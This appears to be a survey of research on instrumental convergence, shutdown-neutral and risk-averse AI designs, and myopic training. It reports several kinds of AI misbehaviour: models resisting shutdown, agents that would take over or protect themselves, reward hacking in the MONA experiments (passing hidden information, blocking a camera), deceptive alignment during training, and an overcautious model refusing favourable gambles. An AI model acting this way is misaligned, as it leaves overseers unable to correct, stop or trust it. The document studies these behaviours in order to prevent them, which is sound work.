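The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Without knowing an agent's goal, we don't know which kind it is, so calling either position more powerful wouldn't help us predict its choice.

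Absolute power is an exception because no position is better for either agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. However, the easy-to-please agent gains nothing by moving from the first position to absolute power, so it would give up nothing to make the move. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless it requires a very large sacrifice or their prospects are already very good. If no AI system has a realistic chance of such power, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for prediction.

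### The argument from exploitation

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the usual argument for it. That argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires the agent to prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Independence requires the agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

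The theorem is not about exploitation, so supporters of the argument add money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes these as situations where an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade C for B, B for A, and then A for C, which it had at the start. If advanced AI systems avoid such losses, and only expected-utility maximizers can avoid them, then advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

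Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to such losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It could trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades, so it can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away A, it would keep B.

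Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to choose against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent knows which choices are coming and can predict what it will choose. Such an agent would not go on if every later option were worse than one available now, so when it does go on, at least one later option satisfies the rule.

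The proof also assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it accepts the principle that an agent shouldn't prefer option A to option B when B never does worse than A. An agent that relies on Thornley's proof may therefore have to give up this principle. Even so, the argument from exploitation succeeds only if every agent with incomplete preferences will lose out, and Thornley's rule makes that doubtful.

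Bales (2023) also concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the argument fails. Thornley traces the error in the AI safety literature to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which left out completeness.

Thornley's rule doesn't protect rank-dependent agents, because their preferences are complete but violate independence. Gustafsson gives a separate money-pump argument against agents that violate independence, and Thornley notes that it assumes completeness. Whether anyone can exploit a rank-dependent agent depends on how it plans.

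### More options without expected utility

Tarsney does not extend the two results to other kinds of agents, but it is possible to check whether they still hold. A resolute chooser that always prefers a better chance of better outcomes is never worse off with a larger set of lotteries, because it can adopt whichever plan it would have chosen from the smaller set and keep to it. The interiority result also holds in full for this agent, because for every lottery in the smaller set, the larger set contains another that shifts some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The same result holds for a resolute chooser with incomplete preferences, as long as it ranks at least two of the outcomes and always prefers such a shift.

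A sophisticated chooser that violates independence can prefer fewer options. Suppose a rank-dependent agent squares the probability of doing at least as well as each better outcome. Someone will toss a fair coin. On heads the agent gets 4 units, and on tails it chooses between 4 units and an 80% chance of 8. After tails, the gamble is worth 0.64 × 8 = 5.12 to the agent, so it gambles. Before the toss, it compares these plans:

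- Always taking the 4 units is worth 4.
- Gambling on tails is worth 4 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.4² = 3.88, because the agent then has a 90% chance of at least 4 units and a 40% chance of 8.

Before the toss, the agent prefers not to gamble but predicts that it will. It will therefore pay up to 0.12 units to have someone remove the gamble, although it could get the same result for free by sticking to a plan. The inclusion result fails for this agent because removing the gamble leaves it with a strictly smaller set of lotteries. With slightly different numbers, the interiority result fails too.

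The same agent may refuse free information. Suppose it must choose between 4 units for certain and a bet that pays 4 if a coin lands heads and gives an 80% chance of 8 if it lands tails. If it chooses before seeing the coin, it takes the 4 units. If it sees the coin first, it will take the gamble on tails. Before looking, it values that prospect at only 3.88 units, so it prefers not to look. The decision theorist Peter Wakker described this aversion to information in 1988, and the philosopher Lara Buchak discussed it for rank-dependent agents in 2010. An expected-utility maximizer never has this reason to avoid free information.

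These failures occur only when an agent can't control what it will do later. Gallow points out that an agent that can bind its later self behaves like a resolute chooser. An AI system that can modify itself might be able to bind its later self, and it would then have no reason to avoid the additional options.

Near-absolute power remains attractive even to a sophisticated chooser that can't bind itself. If the agent in the example could get 8 units whichever way the coin landed, its later self would choose them, and its earlier self would approve. But getting such power might require a gamble, and a rank-dependent agent will refuse some gambles that an expected-utility maximizer would take.

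## Agents designed to lack the incentive: incomplete preferences, risk aversion and short horizons (2023 to 2026)

By 2023, some researchers were treating instrumental convergence as a design problem. If an agent's preferences determine whether it pursues survival and resources, developers might be able to train it to have preferences that make pursuing them unattractive.

### Preferences that ignore the agent's lifespan

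Thornley (2024) considered an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that, in this model, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to get with one.

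The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its own later choices, is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself, and is indifferent to replacing one part of a lottery with another it likes equally. Lastly, it assumes that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it never objects to a higher chance of the one it prefers.

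Completeness isn't one of these conditions, so having some incomplete preferences doesn't make an agent safe. Rank-dependent agents are a partial exception, because they can violate the last condition. Suppose an agent squares the probability of the better outcome. It gets 4 units if it shuts down and an 80% chance of 8 if it doesn't, which it values at 5.12. If the button is certain to be pressed and the agent can only halve that probability, interfering is worth 3.88, less than the 4 from shutting down, so it leaves the button alone. If the probability is already one half and the agent can reduce it to zero, it interferes, because that raises the value from 3.88 to 5.12.

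*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes Thornley's second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. Thornley's solution is to remove these preferences by designing the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. In a ten-step trajectory, the agent could prefer making five paperclips to making three, but it would have no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one.

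The agent needs to have incomplete preferences between lifespans rather than be indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between one short life and each of two long ones, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two long ones, and it would have no reason to do its job well. In a 2025 follow-up, Thornley proved that the condition, together with some others, produces an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of different lifespans. Such an agent won't give up anything to stay switched on.

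Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents like this in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward favors agents that vary their lifespan and collect many coins for the lifespan they get. The researchers score the agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(length l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l)

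With two possible lifespans, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Thorstad reports that the trained agents scored near the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the second measure, Usefulness, hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press the button to get three more steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent gets two coins and a neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both score 1 for Usefulness. If the longer life offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad compares this way of measuring to the reasoning of someone who thinks they will be better off having kept the money, whether or not they end up in jail for tax evasion.

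The agent performs worse only when it can change its own lifespan, and with two possible lifespans the loss is at most half of what the best policy collects. This loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that extends its life whenever this helps its work has the incentive that Thornley wants to remove. Developers could avoid much of the loss by deciding how long the agent runs.

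Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of these designs. An agent that prefers to continue can still prefer to stop when asked, since the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and then warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions, though none of these tests involved a model with a lot to gain by surviving.

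Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying one. This violates continuity instead of completeness. It may also create a new problem, because the agent would give up anything else for a slightly higher probability of obeying, much like Bostrom's paperclip maker recounting its paperclips.

### Paying a risk-averse agent

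Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest a different approach in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by a research organization. They propose paying AI systems to cooperate, so that a system with unintended goals has something to lose by rebelling. A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe. They therefore recommend training systems to approximate this utility function, where w is wealth in dollars:

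u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Utility can't exceed 1, so a gamble with a 50% chance of unlimited resources and a 50% chance of nothing is worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of $394 is worth slightly more. If the system discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if the system expects to be paid with probability q and to rebel successfully with probability p, the payment must exceed −100 × ln(1 − p/q) dollars to outbid rebellion. When q is 99%, that is about $70 if rebellion has a 50% chance of success and about $460 if it has a 98% chance. If the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive, no amount is large enough.

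This agent still maximizes expected utility. It weights outcomes by their actual probabilities, and its caution comes entirely from the shape of its utility function. Forethought prefers this design to rank-dependent weighting because the agent satisfies the independence axiom, so the usual money pumps don't work on it and it has less reason to abandon its risk aversion on reflection. Its attitude to a given gamble also stays the same as it gets richer.

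The upper limit on utility matters at least as much. A rank-dependent agent that values resources linearly and squares the probability of the better outcome would want more than a quarter of the universe in exchange for a 50% chance of all of it, even if that share were guaranteed.

The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, since money is a good payment only because it helps with almost any goal. Goal Realization still holds for this agent, which will pursue resources it can get safely. Too much risk aversion can encourage theft. If the choice is between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10, the recommended agent cooperates, but an agent eight times as risk-averse would steal.

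One objection is that a cautious system can wait until it is more capable. A guaranteed $800 gives it a utility of about 0.9997, so it will rebel only if it is more than 99.97% sure of success, but it might eventually become that sure. Forethought replies that developers could first pay less powerful systems to reveal their goals and help align later ones. This helps only if the work is good, and alignment research is hard to judge. Developers could delay payment until they can evaluate the work, but a five-year delay would raise the $394 to about $633.

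Another objection is that the agent might take over to prevent disasters, because its utility function has no lower limit and it therefore cares enormously about avoiding very bad outcomes. Forethought answers with the example of an agent that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but about half the time the agent receives its pay and makes 394 blue paperclips, which offsets about 98% of the loss in utility. If the agent cooperates, the chance of a catastrophe without payment is 9.8%, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

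This answer works only if the agent can receive and spend its pay during the catastrophe. It may not be able to if the catastrophe is its own permanent shutdown.

### When caution means self-protection

Risk aversion discourages an agent from rebelling when rebellion is the riskier option, but it can encourage it when the agent might lose everything by carrying on as normal.

In the earlier T-period example, let T = 10, and suppose a working agent faces an 8% chance that someone switches it off at the start, leaving it with nothing. It can remove this risk by giving up one period of work.

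| Agent | Value of working on | Value of protecting itself | Choice | Protects itself if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 9.2 | 9 | Works on | 10% |
| Square-root utility | 2.91 | 3 | Protects itself | 5.1% |
| Rank-dependent (squares the probability of the better outcome) | 8.46 | 9 | Protects itself | 5.1% |
| Bounded utility, 1−e^(−0.2x) for x units | 0.795 | 0.835 | Protects itself | 3.5% |
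| Cares only about the first period | 0.92 | 0 | Works on | Never |

The bounded agent never takes the 60% gamble for resources, however long its horizon, but it is the quickest to protect itself. It makes both choices because it prefers the more certain option. Thornley's agent, which has no preferences between lifespans, keeps working whatever the risk of being switched off. If it lasts ten periods, it gets ten units by working and nine by protecting itself. If someone switches it off at the start, it gets nothing either way.

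Payment could help here too. If each of the three risk-averse agents received 3.5 units for its goals whenever someone switched it off, all three would keep working. Developers who want cautious systems to accept shutdown therefore need to reduce what those systems lose from it, as well as make rebellion risky.

### Training risk aversion into language models

AI systems don't seem to be becoming risk-averse on their own. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble the same as a guaranteed 7.57 tokens. The equivalent figure was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5, an exception, was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. These were mostly hypothetical choices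 at even odds, and the researchers warn that they may not predict how models act as agents.

Developers can't safely train a system on real opportunities to take over, so any risk aversion must carry over from small gambles to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on low-stakes gambles and then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes, where one option represented cooperating. Before training, the model chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time.

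| Training method | Rate of choosing to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions where options tie for best | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other sizes of Qwen and in two other model families. Much of the risk aversion carried over even when the stakes rose by as much as 98 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging. But even the best methods failed in about three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is too unreliable for a failsafe.

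Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make models risk-averse by describing a character instead of showing them correct choices. They wrote twelve versions of a short first-person text, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". A copy of the model with this text in its prompt served as the teacher for a copy without it. The training situations were open-ended and excluded the two-option menus with explicit probabilities that the test uses. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

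On the original test, the Gemma models learned to behave much like their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on Zhang and colleagues' gambles. On Gemma, the methods that used those gambles did as well as character training or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

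The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer short-term rewards in their answers to a questionnaire about AI risks. This was the largest consistent change that Dhoot and colleagues hadn't aimed for. Answers about survival moved in different directions across the models, so there is no clear sign of the self-protection in the table above. But a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a model would do if it faced shutdown.

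### Short horizons

A preference for short-term rewards might make a system safer, but "short horizon" can mean several things. An agent may discount the future steeply, or care fully about everything up to the end of its task and nothing afterwards. The term can also describe a system trained only on short-term results, though such training doesn't guarantee that the system's goals are short-term.

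Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of steep discounting. An agent earns r per step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead take over at a cost C, earning nothing in the first step and r in every later one. Taking over is better when

γr/(1−γ) − C > r/(1−γ(1−p)).

Suppose p is 1%. At γ = 0.99, taking over brings 99r before costs and cooperating brings about 50r, so the agent takes over unless takeover costs more than about 49r. At γ = 0.9, taking over brings 9r and cooperating 9.2r, so the agent cooperates even if takeover is free. When C is zero, the agent takes over only if γ is above 1/(1+√p), which is about 0.91 here. Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, so an agent's attitude to the risk of failure makes no difference.

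Steep discounting can therefore eliminate the incentive in this model, but the protection it gives depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, an agent with γ = 0.9 still cares a good deal about the next decade. Even a myopic agent will seize resources that pay off within the current step, and a faster or more capable agent can do more in one step.

A cut-off at the end of the task removes any reason to gain power that would be useful only afterwards, but the agent still has a reason to survive until it finishes. The models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment had unfinished problems to solve, so their resistance wouldn't require any goal beyond the task.

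Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski developed much of the case for myopia on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model has reason to fake good behavior during training only if it cares about what happens after the current episode. A myopic model cares only about the question in front of it, so it gains nothing by behaving well now to pursue other goals later. Demski's *Partial Agency*, also from 2019, considered systems that optimize in some directions but not others, such as a predictor that adjusts its predictions to fit the world but never acts on the world to make them come true.

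Training such a system is harder. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues tested learning agents in a game where choosing the higher immediate reward lowers the next one. A myopic agent should always choose the higher immediate reward, but some agents trained with a discount factor of γ = 0 learned to give it up for later rewards. One cause was an outer training process that selected agents for their results over longer periods. Mark Xu and Hubinger raised a separate problem in 2021. A model whose goal covers only its own episode might still cooperate with copies of itself in other episodes if it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.

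Myopia may also make an agent less useful. Forethought notes that making scientific discoveries and running businesses seem to require caring about what happens beyond the immediate future. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA, a training method meant to avoid this problem by leaving the foresight to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for all its consequences, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for how promising the overseer judges it to be. The system can then learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why they are worthwhile.

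Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In the second, ordinary training taught a model reviewing loan applications to pass hidden information to its own later step. In the third, a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in more. MONA largely prevented these strategies without the overseer having to detect them.

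Blocking the camera is a small case of instrumental convergence, since it helps the agent only by preventing someone from stopping it later. MONA removes the training signal for steps like this unless the overseer approves of them. It doesn't help if a single action can both disable the overseer and collect the reward, and it makes the system less useful when the overseer can't recognize a good first step. Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that if overseers approve actions because of their expected long-term consequences, myopic training may still favor a system that plans for those consequences itself.
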